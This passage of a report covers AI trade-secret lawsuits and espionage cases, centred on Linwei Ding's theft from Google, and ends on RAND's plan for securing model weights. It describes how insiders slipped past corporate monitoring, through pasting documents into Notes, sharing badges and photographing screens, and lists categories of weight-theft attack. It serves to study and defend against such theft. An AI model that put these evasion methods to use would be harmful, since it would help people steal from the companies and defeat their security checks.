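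The day before xAI sued, FBI agents searched Li's home, car and hotel room and took three phones and several computers, according to his court filings, as described by Beck Reed Riden. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reported that Li's lawyer worried that obeying the civil court might force Li to incriminate himself. Judge Rita Lin later ruled that Li had to sit for questioning but could refuse to answer particular questions.

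On 2 September Lin issued a temporary restraining order. It required Li to hand over his devices and accounts for inspection, and it barred him from any generative AI work at OpenAI or another competitor until xAI confirmed that its information was gone, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025). He also could not discuss generative AI with a competitor's employees. For a time, a California judge restricted Li much as a non-compete would, based on evidence about files rather than the job he had chosen. OpenAI withdrew its offer, and Li never worked there. xAI's case against him was still going in June 2026.

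xAI also sued OpenAI itself in September 2025, with much less success. It said that eight employees had left for OpenAI in quick succession, that Li and another engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, had copied source code before leaving, and that both had been in touch with the same OpenAI recruiter over the encrypted app Signal. OpenAI (2025) denied improperly encouraging anyone to leave and said its hiring was lawful. It also said that Fraiture had deleted any xAI material before he started work.

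Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 because xAI had described what its former employees did, but not what OpenAI did. She let xAI refile, and the new complaint focused on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI argued that OpenAI was behind on some training techniques that Li understood, and that OpenAI wanted to learn about them.

On 15 June Lin dismissed the case a second time and did not let xAI amend its complaint again. She wrote that employers routinely ask candidates about their past work, and that treating such questions as encouragement to steal could expose any employer to a lawsuit, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit in July.

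The restraining order against Li protected xAI's code by keeping him out of OpenAI, but it weakened xAI's case against OpenAI, because xAI could no longer plausibly say that OpenAI had used whatever he took. Beck Reed Riden sees a more general difficulty in proving that a competitor used a stolen training technique. A company can find a copied machine part by buying its rival's product and taking it apart, but a finished AI model may show no sign of the stolen technique, and even the people who built the model cannot fully explain how it works.

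Courts accept indirect evidence that trade secrets were taken. In a 2019 case, a judge granted the self-driving car company WeRide an injunction partly because a former executive's new company had shown advanced driving only ten weeks after another WeRide employee's last day. WeRide's expert said nobody could have developed it independently in that time. The new company had also put its radar in the same unusual place on the roof, where WeRide's code would need it to be. AI companies release better models so often that a suspicious improvement is harder to spot. This also helps a spy's employer, since an AI company may never learn that somebody else is using its ideas.

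### Apple and OpenAI

The dispute between Apple and OpenAI is about consumer devices, not AI models. OpenAI plans to sell its own hardware and hired the people to make it largely from Apple, about 45 miles away in Cupertino. More than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI. On 10 July 2026, Apple sued OpenAI, its hardware company io Products, and two former Apple employees, Chang Liu and Tang Tan. Apple claims that OpenAI used interviews and new employees to get confidential designs. It does not claim that hiring its former employees was illegal, according to Anadolu Agency's *Could Apple's lawsuit become OpenAI's biggest legal threat?*.

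Apple alleges that OpenAI asked some candidates to bring physical parts, prototypes or design files to interviews. It also alleges that Liu downloaded engineering documents and told a former colleague how to copy files without alerting Apple's security systems, and that OpenAI passed around an internal Apple document about its checks on departing employees. Mondaq's *Apple's Trade Secret Claims Could Disrupt OpenAI's Hardware Plans* adds that OpenAI allegedly told recruits not to reveal where they were going, so they would keep access to Apple's systems during their notice period. If true, this would defeat the kind of check that caught Xiaolang Zhang in 2018.

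Apple also says a shared supplier used one of Apple's metal-finishing processes for OpenAI because it was misled into thinking Apple had agreed. OpenAI denies wrongdoing and says Apple is presenting ordinary job interviews as theft.

At a hearing on 14 October, Judge Edward Davila said he was "highly likely" to side with Apple and issue an injunction. OpenAI then agreed not to use the disputed information while the case continues, and to have 14 employees' devices copied for examination, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple*. Apple has since described the agreement as an order to stop using its information. OpenAI entered into it voluntarily, but the judge can enforce it.

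OpenAI filed its own claims against Apple on 27 November. It alleges that an employee who left Apple for OpenAI and returned six months later sent more than 100 confidential files to personal accounts, and later presented OpenAI's product plans to senior Apple executives. Apple denies obtaining OpenAI's secrets through him. *Apple vs OpenAI* (2026) notes that neither company has proved any theft in court and that the trial is due to begin on 19 July 2027.

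None of these lawsuits accuses a foreign government, but they show how information can move between neighbouring companies, and a foreign intelligence service could use the same routes. The lawsuits also come from competitors with strong reasons to hurt one another. OpenAI called xAI's lawsuit harassment, and a company losing hundreds of engineers might well sue partly to discourage others from leaving.

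### Does density itself cause more spying?

The cluster plausibly makes spying easier, but nobody has shown that it causes more theft. Hackers do not need to be near their target. The intruders in Operation Aurora could have reached Google's source code just as easily if Google had been in Nebraska. For attacks of this kind, a company's network security matters more than which firms are nearby.

Most known cases come from the Bay Area, but so do most of the companies worth stealing from. If the region held 60 per cent of the world's valuable AI secrets, one would expect about 60 per cent of the thefts to happen there even if clustering made no difference. Showing that density matters would require finding more cases per employee there than elsewhere, and nobody has published the numbers needed to make that comparison.

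Thefts in the Bay Area may also be more likely to come to light because federal prosecutors and FBI agents there have handled technology cases for decades. In May 2026, Craig Missakian, the US Attorney for the Northern District of California, which includes the Bay Area, named trade-secret theft and economic espionage involving foreign adversaries such as China among his top priorities. "There is no more important national security issue," he said, according to Bloomberg Law's *Silicon Valley Prosecutor Targets Foreign Corporate Spying* (2026). With more investigators looking, prosecutions could rise even if thefts did not.

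A cluster can also help defenders. FBI regional offices brief AI companies on insider threats, Axios reported, and one office can reach many companies in an afternoon. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all given their employees similar warnings about outsiders. If a suspicious "investor" approaches engineers at three companies, their security teams can share what they know, provided they are willing to tell competitors about the approach.

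Taiwan has a similar cluster in Hsinchu, where TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, has its headquarters among suppliers and other chip companies. In August 2025 Taiwanese prosecutors charged three people over secrets about TSMC's 2-nanometre process, then its most advanced. They said that a former TSMC engineer who had joined Tokyo Electron, a Japanese equipment maker, got the information from former colleagues to help his new employer win more of TSMC's business. Tokyo Electron said it had found no evidence that it had told anyone to obtain the information. The alleged route closely resembles those in the Bay Area, with a nearby supplier, a change of employer and former colleagues still at the old one.

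Other TSMC cases have little to do with living nearby, since they involve people who joined companies overseas. In November 2025 TSMC sued Lo Wei-jen, a former senior vice president who had joined Intel in the United States, because it feared he would pass on its secrets. Intel denied the allegation. Liang Mong-song, a leading TSMC researcher, had earlier gone to Samsung in South Korea, and in 2015 Taiwan's Supreme Court upheld an order barring him from working there until the end of that year.

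Taiwan allows non-compete agreements of up to two years if the employer pays compensation, yet TSMC has faced insider cases. California's ban on such agreements therefore cannot fully explain the cases in the Bay Area. The ban may still affect how often people change jobs and how soon their knowledge reaches a competitor.

The comparison with chips is also limited because using TSMC's secrets requires a factory that costs billions of dollars. Andrew Grotto, a former White House cybersecurity official, told Axios that AI is different because it is code, which others can put to use quickly. This applies more to a short algorithmic insight than to designs for Google's custom chips, and even the insight is of little use without computing power. Where it does apply, a careless conversation in San Francisco could be more valuable to a spy than one in Hsinchu.

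Better evidence would come from comparing offices of the same company. Google could count suspicious approaches and confirmed leaks per thousand employees in Mountain View, London and a smaller office, looking only at people with similar jobs and access to similar secrets. Security rules would be much the same in each office, but employment law would differ between California and London. To control for the law, researchers could compare San Francisco with Los Angeles, where the same employment law applies but fewer AI researchers live close together.

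Anyone comparing theft between cities would have to account for some offices being better at noticing spies. A company could run the same test in each city by hiring people to pose as recruiters or investors, having them approach employees, and recording how many employees talked and how many reported the approach. A company that moved a research team out of San Francisco could also compare records from before and after the move, if it kept them. Some people already want to move sensitive research out of the region, and these results would help show whether that would reduce theft or only inconvenience researchers.

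## The Google case: Linwei Ding, 2022 to 2026

In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding of stealing AI trade secrets from Google, and of economic espionage for doing so to benefit China's government. An FBI official called it the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft*. Seven months later the trial judge threw out the economic espionage part of the verdict.

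Ding grew up in China and moved to California at 23. He took a master's degree at the University of Southern California and worked for two chip-design companies, Marvell and Cadence, before Google hired him as a software engineer in 2019, according to The Wire China, which reported on his trial. His job was to write software that made AI chips work efficiently in Google's data centres. The job gave him legitimate access to confidential information about the hardware, the software and the AI models running on them, according to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025).

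### What Ding copied

A large AI model does not fit on one chip, so engineers split the training work among thousands of chips, which must constantly exchange results. A slow connection or a badly scheduled job leaves expensive hardware idle. Google trains its models partly on a chip it designed, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), and partly on graphics processing units (GPUs) that it buys from another company.

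Prosecutors sorted the stolen secrets into seven categories: three for TPUs, two for Google's GPU machines, and two for a custom network card that takes over networking tasks from a server's main processor. None of the categories included model weights.

Reuters reported that some of the chip designs were meant to give Google an edge over Amazon and Microsoft, its rivals in cloud computing, and to make it less dependent on Nvidia. A Chinese company would have had a further reason to want this know-how, because US export controls have restricted China's access to the best AI chips since 2022 and it would have needed to get more out of the chips it had.

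### A job offer and the first uploads

Ding began talking to a recruiter in China in August 2020. By early 2022 the recruiter had put him in touch with six companies, without much success. One company thought he lacked experience in GPU research, and another worried that he was too used to Google's own systems. In April 2022 the recruiter introduced him to Yuan Ye, chairman of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, a young company looking for a chief technology officer. The two men spoke by video in May.

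On 21 May 2022 Ding uploaded 129 files to a personal Google account. He had copied text and screenshots from Google's internal documents into the Notes application on his work laptop, then converted the notes to PDFs. By the end of July he had uploaded nearly 600 documents this way, and he continued until 2 May 2023. In June 2022 Rongshu offered him a job with a salary of 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800), an annual bonus and company stock.

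That August, Yuan asked Ding whether he knew Moma, Google's internal website, and suggested he tell Rongshu's software team about it. Ding said it would be better to wait until he was back in China. When asked about confidentiality, he replied that the documents were confidential but that what a person knew was not once they had left the job. California law makes a similar distinction between an employee's skills and an employer's secrets. But Ding still worked at Google, and he already had hundreds of its documents in his own account.

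Ding was in China from late October 2022 to late March 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT during this trip, and Ding and Yuan soon drew up a plan to buy a large number of Nvidia chips and build a supercomputer for training language models. In April 2023 they pitched it to several leading Chinese investors, none of whom invested. One, Sinovation Ventures, wanted more detail on how the system would work. Prosecutors later argued that Ding uploaded more Google documents when investors asked for technical details (Bloomberg Government, *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent*, 2026). Ding left Rongshu at the end of April.

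### Zhisuan

On 30 May 2023 Ding applied to MiraclePlus, a Beijing start-up programme run by Lu Qi, a former Microsoft executive. MiraclePlus asked for a product demonstration, and Ding sent a video in August. Prosecutors said the video showed him explaining technology that Google had built. They also said he listed a Google vice president as a reference without asking him, set up an email account in the man's name, and downloaded a voice-changing program the day before MiraclePlus was due to call. It is unclear whether the call took place, but MiraclePlus accepted him.

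Ding incorporated his company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, in October. It proposed to sell a cluster management system, software that assigns work to thousands of chips. Ding looked for customers and partners, several of them linked to the Chinese state. In early November he told Lu that Lingang Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai, would invest 10 million yuan if Lu also took part. He met officials from a government-backed industrial zone in Chongqing, and Zhisuan signed a cooperation agreement with a university in Sichuan.

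He presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing on 24 November 2023, while still working for Google. On one slide, he claimed to be one of fewer than ten people in the world who could build a computing platform with tens of thousands of chips. Five days later, he sent colleagues a company document containing the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", referring to Google's platform.

Around the start of December, Ding applied to a talent programme in Shanghai's Xuhui district. Chinese talent programmes offer salaries, research money and laboratory space to people who bring expertise from abroad. In his application, Ding promised to help China reach an international standard in computing infrastructure. A Zhisuan memo dated 14 December described a plan to market the company's services to government agencies and universities. Prosecutors later relied heavily on these documents to prove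 espionage, but Ding wrote them more than six months after his main series of uploads ended.

### What Google missed

Google had software to monitor files leaving its network, but Ding's copying method made it less effective. Matt Linton, a member of Google's security team, testified that pasting text into Notes removed details the software used to spot suspicious transfers, such as the author's Google identifier and the folder a document came from. Google also had to sort through about six million events a day recorded by its software for tracking uploads and downloads.

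A second control compared each employee's badge records with the location of their computer. If someone's badge opened a door in California while their account connected from another country, the system should have produced an "Impossible Location Signal" and alerted the security team. Ding gave his badge to his intern and asked her to scan it while he was away. She did so on 4, 6 and 8 December 2023, while his laptop was in China, but Google failed to notice the mismatch. The intern testified that Ding had not told her he was raising money for a start-up, and that employees often scanned badges for one another after Google began requiring people to return to the office.

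Google did notice a smaller upload on 2 December, when Ding sent 66 files to a second personal account. Some contained information about Google employees, and the security team suspected that he was about to leave and recruit colleagues. An investigator, Bradley Fuller, questioned him by video on 8 December at 9 a.m. in California, which was 1 a.m. in China. Fuller noticed that the room was dark and thought Ding was not in the office. Ding denied having another job and signed a statement that he had deleted all Google's confidential information, and Fuller closed the case.

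On 8 December, Google already had the records it needed to catch Ding. Three weeks later, it searched the history of his network activity and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. If Fuller had searched that far back on the day, he would have had good reason to doubt Ding's signed statement.

A tip from outside Google exposed Ding. Two or three days after he resigned on 26 December, someone whose identity is not public told the company about his presentation in Beijing. Google suspended his access, searched his records and checked its camera footage, which showed the intern scanning Ding's badge. The next morning Ding came to the campus on a guest badge and tried repeatedly to log in. He then deleted thousands of PDF files from his laptop before Google locked it remotely.

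Google referred the case to the FBI on 5 January 2024. Agents searched Ding's home on 6 January, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket. A week later they searched his online accounts and found more than 1,000 Google files. "The work of Google security with their insider threat was horrific," Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence intelligence official, told The Wire China. His criticism is fair about the missed uploads and the interview, but Google acted within hours of getting the tip.

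### How many files Ding took

The first indictment, in March 2024, charged Ding with four counts of trade-secret theft and alleged that he took more than 500 confidential files, according to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft*. In February 2025, prosecutors raised the alleged total to more than 1,000 files and charged him with seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, one of each for every category of secret.

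By the time of the trial, the number of uploaded documents was 1,255, with about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*. Prosecutors alleged that only 105 of these documents, with 2,425 pages, contained trade secrets, or about one document in 12 and one page in six. The Justice Department's later figure of "more than two thousand pages" therefore covers only the alleged trade secrets.

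### The trial

Prosecutors told the jury that Ding wanted to get rich, make his company succeed and help organisations controlled by the Chinese government. They said he meant to help at least one of them develop an AI supercomputer and custom chips. Their expert witnesses testified that the documents would let him skip large parts of a design process that had taken Google more than ten years. Prosecutors also said that his nationality was not the issue and that starting a company in China was not a crime.

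Ding's lawyers said he had kept notes to remember his own work, as he had done since his first day at Google. They also argued that the documents were not trade secrets. They said that more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of them and that Google's system for labelling confidential documents was incoherent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). In closing arguments, they added that some of the documents carried no confidentiality notice and that Google had already published some of the information in patents, Bloomberg Government reported. Prosecutors had written in the indictment that Google restricted the secrets to employees who needed them for their jobs.

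The defence also said that Ding had never used, sold or passed on the documents. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent the alleged secrets to anyone, or even opened the notes after uploading them. The defence's technical expert, Steve Novak, thought it very implausible that anyone could rebuild Google's system, or parts of it, from the 105 documents. Prosecutors said the demonstration video explained Google's technology and an executive at MiraclePlus had watched it, but a video of a product reveals much less than its designs would.

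The jury had to decide whether the documents were secret and what Ding meant to do when he took them. It did not need to find that he had used any of them. After about three hours, it convicted him on all 14 counts.

### Why the judge overturned the espionage convictions

Judge Vince Chhabria had doubts about the espionage charges before the trial. In April 2025 he said he could not "shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. That June he said their claim that Ding had wanted to benefit China rather than himself was dubious.

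Chhabria nevertheless refused to dismiss the charges. Ding argued that he could not have committed espionage, because no government had sponsored the theft. According to Courthouse News, Chhabria replied that the law does not require a government sponsor, despite the word "espionage" in its title. Prosecutors also did not have to prove that Ding had given anything to a government. They still had to show that he knew or intended that his theft would benefit the Chinese state. The judge thought that such a "benefit" could include a strategic advantage or an improved reputation, according to PYMNTS.

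The case depended on what Ding intended when he took the files. Prosecutors had told the jury that he committed the thefts by uploading files between May 2022 and April 2023, but their best evidence of his interest in the Chinese government dated from September to December 2023. At a hearing in June 2026, Chhabria said it was very hard to conclude what Ding had intended in April from what he did that autumn. Prosecutor Casey Boome replied that a reasonable jury could find that Ding had planned to work with state bodies as early as May 2022.

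The prosecutors also pointed to December 2023, when Ding downloaded the files from his online account to his own computer. By then he had approached a state-owned company and was applying to the talent programme. But Chhabria said the thefts were complete in April, and that prosecutors had not argued at trial that the download was another theft. Ding's lawyer, Grant Fondo, said the prosecutors could have fixed the problem with a few sentences to the jury.

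On 29 June Chhabria upheld the theft convictions. He found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had intended to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the secrets, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). On 20 August he acquitted Ding of economic espionage. He wrote that the evidence did not indicate that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding intended to give the government trade secrets. The evidence merely suggested, he wrote, that by late 2023 Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

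Selling China a powerful computing system might still benefit its government, especially on the broad reading of "benefit" that Chhabria had adopted in 2025. Much of the weakness in the prosecution's case therefore came from the timing of Ding's application to the talent programme. If he had applied in the spring of 2022, before the first upload, the same application would have been much better evidence of espionage.

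His disorganisation may also have helped him. Chhabria described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The lawyers Adams and Brown (2026) argue in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that a defendant's ineptitude can weaken the proof that he meant to help a foreign government.

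### The sentence and the appeals

On 1 September 2026 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison and two years of supervised release. NDTV Profit reported that federal guidelines recommended zero to six months. Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. They said he was the main carer for his eight-year-old son, that Zhisuan no longer operated and that Ding might have to leave the United States.

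Chhabria thought a sentence without prison would be too light to deter others. He now called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property", according to Mint. This is hard to reconcile with his description in August, unless he meant that Ding copied the files methodically but had no clear plan for using them.

The judge also ordered Ding to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. Most reports put the additional fine at $25,000, but *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) puts it at $2,500.

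Other Bay Area engineers have received longer and shorter sentences for trade-secret theft. Anthony Levandowski received 18 months for taking material from Google's self-driving car programme, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. Peter Kim, who took secrets from the chip company Broadcom and consulted them while working for a Chinese start-up, received eight months, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Broadcom Engineer Sentenced To Eight Months In Prison For Theft*. Unlike Ding, both men pleaded guilty.

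The Justice Department has appealed to reinstate the espionage convictions, and Ding has appealed his theft convictions. If the government wins, the appeals court can restore the jury's verdict without a second trial.

### The sanctions on Zhisuan and MiraclePlus

On 19 October 2026 the State Department imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities connected to Ding. They were Zhisuan, MiraclePlus, two of MiraclePlus's investment funds and a business that one of the funds owns, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The department used a January 2023 law on significant thefts of American trade secrets. The law requires the president to choose at least five penalties from a list that includes freezing property, according to the text published by govinfo.

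The State Department said MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan start-up money in return for a share of the company. MiraclePlus denied investing and said Washington had not contacted it beforehand, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. The 2025 indictment says Ding signed an agreement on 20 November 2023 that gave a MiraclePlus affiliate 7 per cent of Zhisuan in exchange for investment. The indictment and MiraclePlus's denial could both be true if the money was never paid, but neither MiraclePlus nor the US government has publicly said that this happened.

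China's commerce ministry objected to the sanctions and said the country's AI progress had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets, according to the Associated Press's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). If Zhisuan is defunct, as Ding's lawyers say, the penalties will mainly hurt MiraclePlus, which has invested in some of China's most promising AI and robotics companies.

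The State Department could impose the sanctions without the government winning its appeal. It accused Zhisuan of knowingly taking part in, or benefiting from, a significant theft of trade secrets, and it did not have to convince a jury that Ding had meant to help Beijing.

### Proving theft and proving espionage

The government had already suffered another defeat in the same federal district that summer. In July 2026, in the middle of the trial, it dropped its economic espionage case against the Pangang Group, the state-owned company that bought DuPont secrets from Walter Liew. The case was 15 years old, and prosecutors cannot bring it again, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*. David Ryan, a lawyer quoted in Munger, Tolles & Olson's *David Ryan Quoted in MLex on DOJ's Midtrial Dismissal* (2026), called it "highly unusual" to give up after a case has reached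 a jury.

Juries can still convict people of economic espionage, and those convictions can survive an appeal. In August 2024, the federal appeals court that covers New York upheld Xiaoqing Zheng's conviction for conspiring to commit economic espionage (Second Circuit, 2024). Liew's espionage conviction also survived. Unlike Ding, Liew had a state-owned customer that wanted the technology and paid him for it.

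John Moolenaar's bill to treat every Chinese company as an instrument of the state would help prosecutors most in cases like Ding's. Chhabria accepted that Ding took the secrets to benefit a company in China, but found too little evidence that he meant to benefit the government. Under the bill, intending to benefit the company could be enough for an espionage conviction, but that would make it much harder to distinguish an engineer who steals for his own start-up from one who steals for a foreign government.

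### The engineers accused of taking secrets to Iran

In February 2026, three weeks after Ding's conviction, prosecutors announced charges against three engineers from San Jose: Samaneh Ghandali, her husband Mohammadjavad Khosravi and her sister Soroor Ghandali. The sisters had worked at Google before moving to another technology company, and Khosravi worked at a third company. The alleged trade secrets included information about processor security and cryptography, according to the Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*. Prosecutors did not accuse them of taking AI models or training methods.

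The indictment alleges that Samaneh Ghandali sent hundreds of Google files to an outside messaging service, in channels labelled with the three defendants' first names. Google's security systems detected her activity in August 2023, and the company cut off her access. She signed a statement about Google's information that prosecutors say was false, as Ding did four months later. She and Khosravi then allegedly looked up how to delete messages and how long a telephone company keeps them.

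Prosecutors say the couple spent the following months photographing hundreds of computer screens. Photographing a screen with a phone leaves no record of a file transfer on the company's network, so this was even harder to detect than Ding's use of Notes. In December 2023, the night before the couple flew to Iran, Samaneh Ghandali allegedly took about 24 pictures of secrets on her husband's work computer. The pictures were then opened in Iran on one of her devices.

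The charges are conspiracy, theft and attempted theft of trade secrets, and obstruction of justice. Obstruction carries up to 20 years in prison, and each theft charge up to 10. When he announced the case, US Attorney Craig Missakian spoke of people who steal technology "to benefit countries that wish us ill", but none of the charges is economic espionage. Prosecutors can therefore win without proving that anyone in Iran's government received the photographs or that the defendants meant to help it. The allegations remain unproven, and the last step the Justice Department announced was a hearing on 20 February 2026 to establish who would represent the defendants.

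## The 2023 OpenAI breach and the first plan for protecting model weights

Linwei Ding took no model weights from Google, but concern about theft shifted towards the models themselves in 2023. That October, OpenAI said it shared the weights of its unreleased models only with its partner Microsoft and was investing in safeguards against insider threats, according to VentureBeat. By then a hacker had stolen information about OpenAI's models, but not their weights.

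### The intrusion at OpenAI

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details of how its technology was designed from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest work. Two people familiar with the incident told The New York Times that the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. The Star carried the Times article as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

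OpenAI's executives told employees about the intrusion at a meeting in San Francisco in April 2023. They decided not to tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also believed he was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, so they saw no threat to national security and did not inform the FBI. The public learned of the breach when the Times reported it in July 2024.

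OpenAI and its critics disagree mostly about how serious the breach was. A Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express in autumn 2026 reported that the hacker took details about GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023. OpenAI replied that he had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. These statements can both be true, because OpenAI released GPT-4 without publishing its size or how it was trained, so a channel that every employee could read might still have contained information new to a competitor. Nobody has published the stolen messages, so outsiders cannot judge how valuable they were.

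The executives' belief that the hacker was a private individual is weak reassurance, because state hackers try to look like private ones and a private hacker can sell what he takes. The FBI might have been able to check who he was. But many people in the industry thought the models of the time were not very dangerous. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said in 2024 that the theft of her company's latest technology would probably not do great harm to society. On that view, the breach was mainly a commercial loss, and OpenAI was entitled to keep it to itself.

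### Aschenbrenner's memo and dismissal

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems more capable than people. In 2023 he wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", Reuters reported. In it, he argued that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its model weights or most important algorithmic insights.

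Aschenbrenner described what followed in a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He first showed the memo to some colleagues and a few leaders, most of whom called it helpful. After a "major security incident" a few weeks later, he sent it to a couple of board members. The board then pressed management about security, and the human resources department gave him a formal warning for going to the board. He said someone in the department told him it was racist to worry about spying by the Chinese Communist Party. He admitted he could have been more diplomatic.

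The dates in this account are hard to reconcile. The Times article treats the incident Aschenbrenner mentioned as the hack of early 2023. But he also said that when he lost his job in spring 2024, he was just short of his "cliff", the date an employee's first shares vest, usually after one year. If his cliff was at one year, he probably joined OpenAI after the hack and could not have written the memo a few weeks before it. He may have meant a different incident, or the time when he learned of this one.

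OpenAI said it fired him for leaking a document about the safety and security measures the company would need on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do anything the human brain can. He had shared the document with three outside researchers for feedback. He said that when he asked what was confidential in it, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He replied that colleagues often shared such documents, that he had removed a reference to a future computing cluster, and that OpenAI had already announced a four-year plan for his team.

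Aschenbrenner also said OpenAI told him that the security memo was the reason it was firing him rather than warning him. OpenAI did not respond to Transformer's June 2024 article, *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. A month later, OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told the Times that the company appreciated his concerns and that they "did not lead to his separation".

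These accounts may conflict less than they appear to. Many employers dismiss someone for a second offence when a first would have brought only a warning. The document could therefore have been the official reason for his dismissal, while the earlier warning over the memo made the penalty harsher. But OpenAI has not said this, and no court has examined the dispute. Aschenbrenner turned down almost $1 million in equity to avoid signing a non-disclosure agreement, which suggests he cared about being free to speak but does not show that his account is right. He later published a widely read essay on the future of AI, which included proposals for government, and used its ideas to start a hedge fund, according to Fortune (2025).

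Five people told Reuters that other employees had raised security concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board even before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022. One complaint was that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could see projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI said that it held much of its most sensitive work separately and that the repository did not contain model weights.

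### Gladstone AI's interviews

Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US federal agencies, looked for similar weaknesses across the industry. Its founders, the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, coordinated with the State Department and spoke to insiders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other companies. They told The Washington Times (2024) that researchers took work laptops to Starbucks, and that some people experimented with AI models on laptops without proper supervision. They thought security was far worse at the smaller companies.

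According to one insider, a security official at an AI company was not worried about Chinese theft, because no Chinese model as good as the company's own had appeared. This reasoning is poor, because a government that stole a model could use it in secret, and a company that stole a training technique might need a year to build anything with it.

Gladstone's findings rest on interviews with people it did not name, and it would not say which company had which problem. The story about the security official is second-hand, and a laptop used in a café may or may not hold secret code. Edouard Harris also said that American AI technology was "being stolen on a routine basis", but the newspaper reported no evidence for this. The State Department said the assessment did not explicitly represent the government's views. Google DeepMind said it took security seriously, while OpenAI and Anthropic did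 not respond. The interviews are reasonable evidence that some employees were careless in 2024, but they cannot show how common this was or whether anyone took advantage of it.

### How RAND built its plan

In May 2024 RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, the first detailed public plan for protecting frontier models. The report focuses on weights partly because they contain the results of all of a company's spending on training, which was reportedly $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Weights are also easier to protect than ideas, since few people need to read them directly.

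The researchers interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, including eight in security. Six others worked on information security for the government. The rest were security specialists from industry, independent AI experts and two specialists in insider threats. The researchers also read academic papers, government guidance and reports of past attacks.

*Securing AI Model Weights* lists 38 ways to steal weights. The researchers usually included a method if they found a real attack that had used it. They also included some new methods that most of the experts who commented thought likely to work, and a few that several experts said states had used in secret.

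| Category | Methods | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a flaw the software's maker does not know about |
| Misusing logins | 4 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password |
| Breaking the access system | 4 | Hiding a weakness in its encryption |
| Going around the access system | 3 | Finding a less protected copy of the weights |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Training an imitation on the model's answers |
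| Reaching isolated data or networks | 3 | Picking up signals that leak from a computer |
| Physical access | 7 | Leaving an infected USB stick in the car park |
| Supply chain | 3 | Tampering with software the company uses |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Getting an agent hired |

Some of these methods are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that RAND says gives an attacker full control of a computer. A company has to defend against every category of attack, since excellent network security does not protect against a bribed employee.

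Experts scored each method's feasibility from 1 (low) to 5 (high) for five grades of attacker, assuming the target was an average technology company with ordinary security. The researchers showed them draft scores, asked for corrections and held workshops to debate them in person. The final scores are rough averages. Eight methods scored 1 for the three weaker grades of attacker but higher for at least one of the two strongest, so a company that prepares only for criminals may overlook them.

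### Five grades of attacker

RAND calls the grades operational capacities, or OC1 to OC5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce the definitions in their 2026 report.

| Grade | Attacker | People and time | Budget, up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | One person, several days | $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten people, several months | $1 million |
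| OC4 | Leading state's standard operation | 100 people, one year | $10 million |
| OC5 | Leading state's top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion |

The budget covers a single operation and excludes what the attacker already has, which matters most for states. An intelligence service may have spent decades building hacking tools and access to telephone networks, and it can reuse them at little cost. The most capable countries can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5.

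### Five levels of defence

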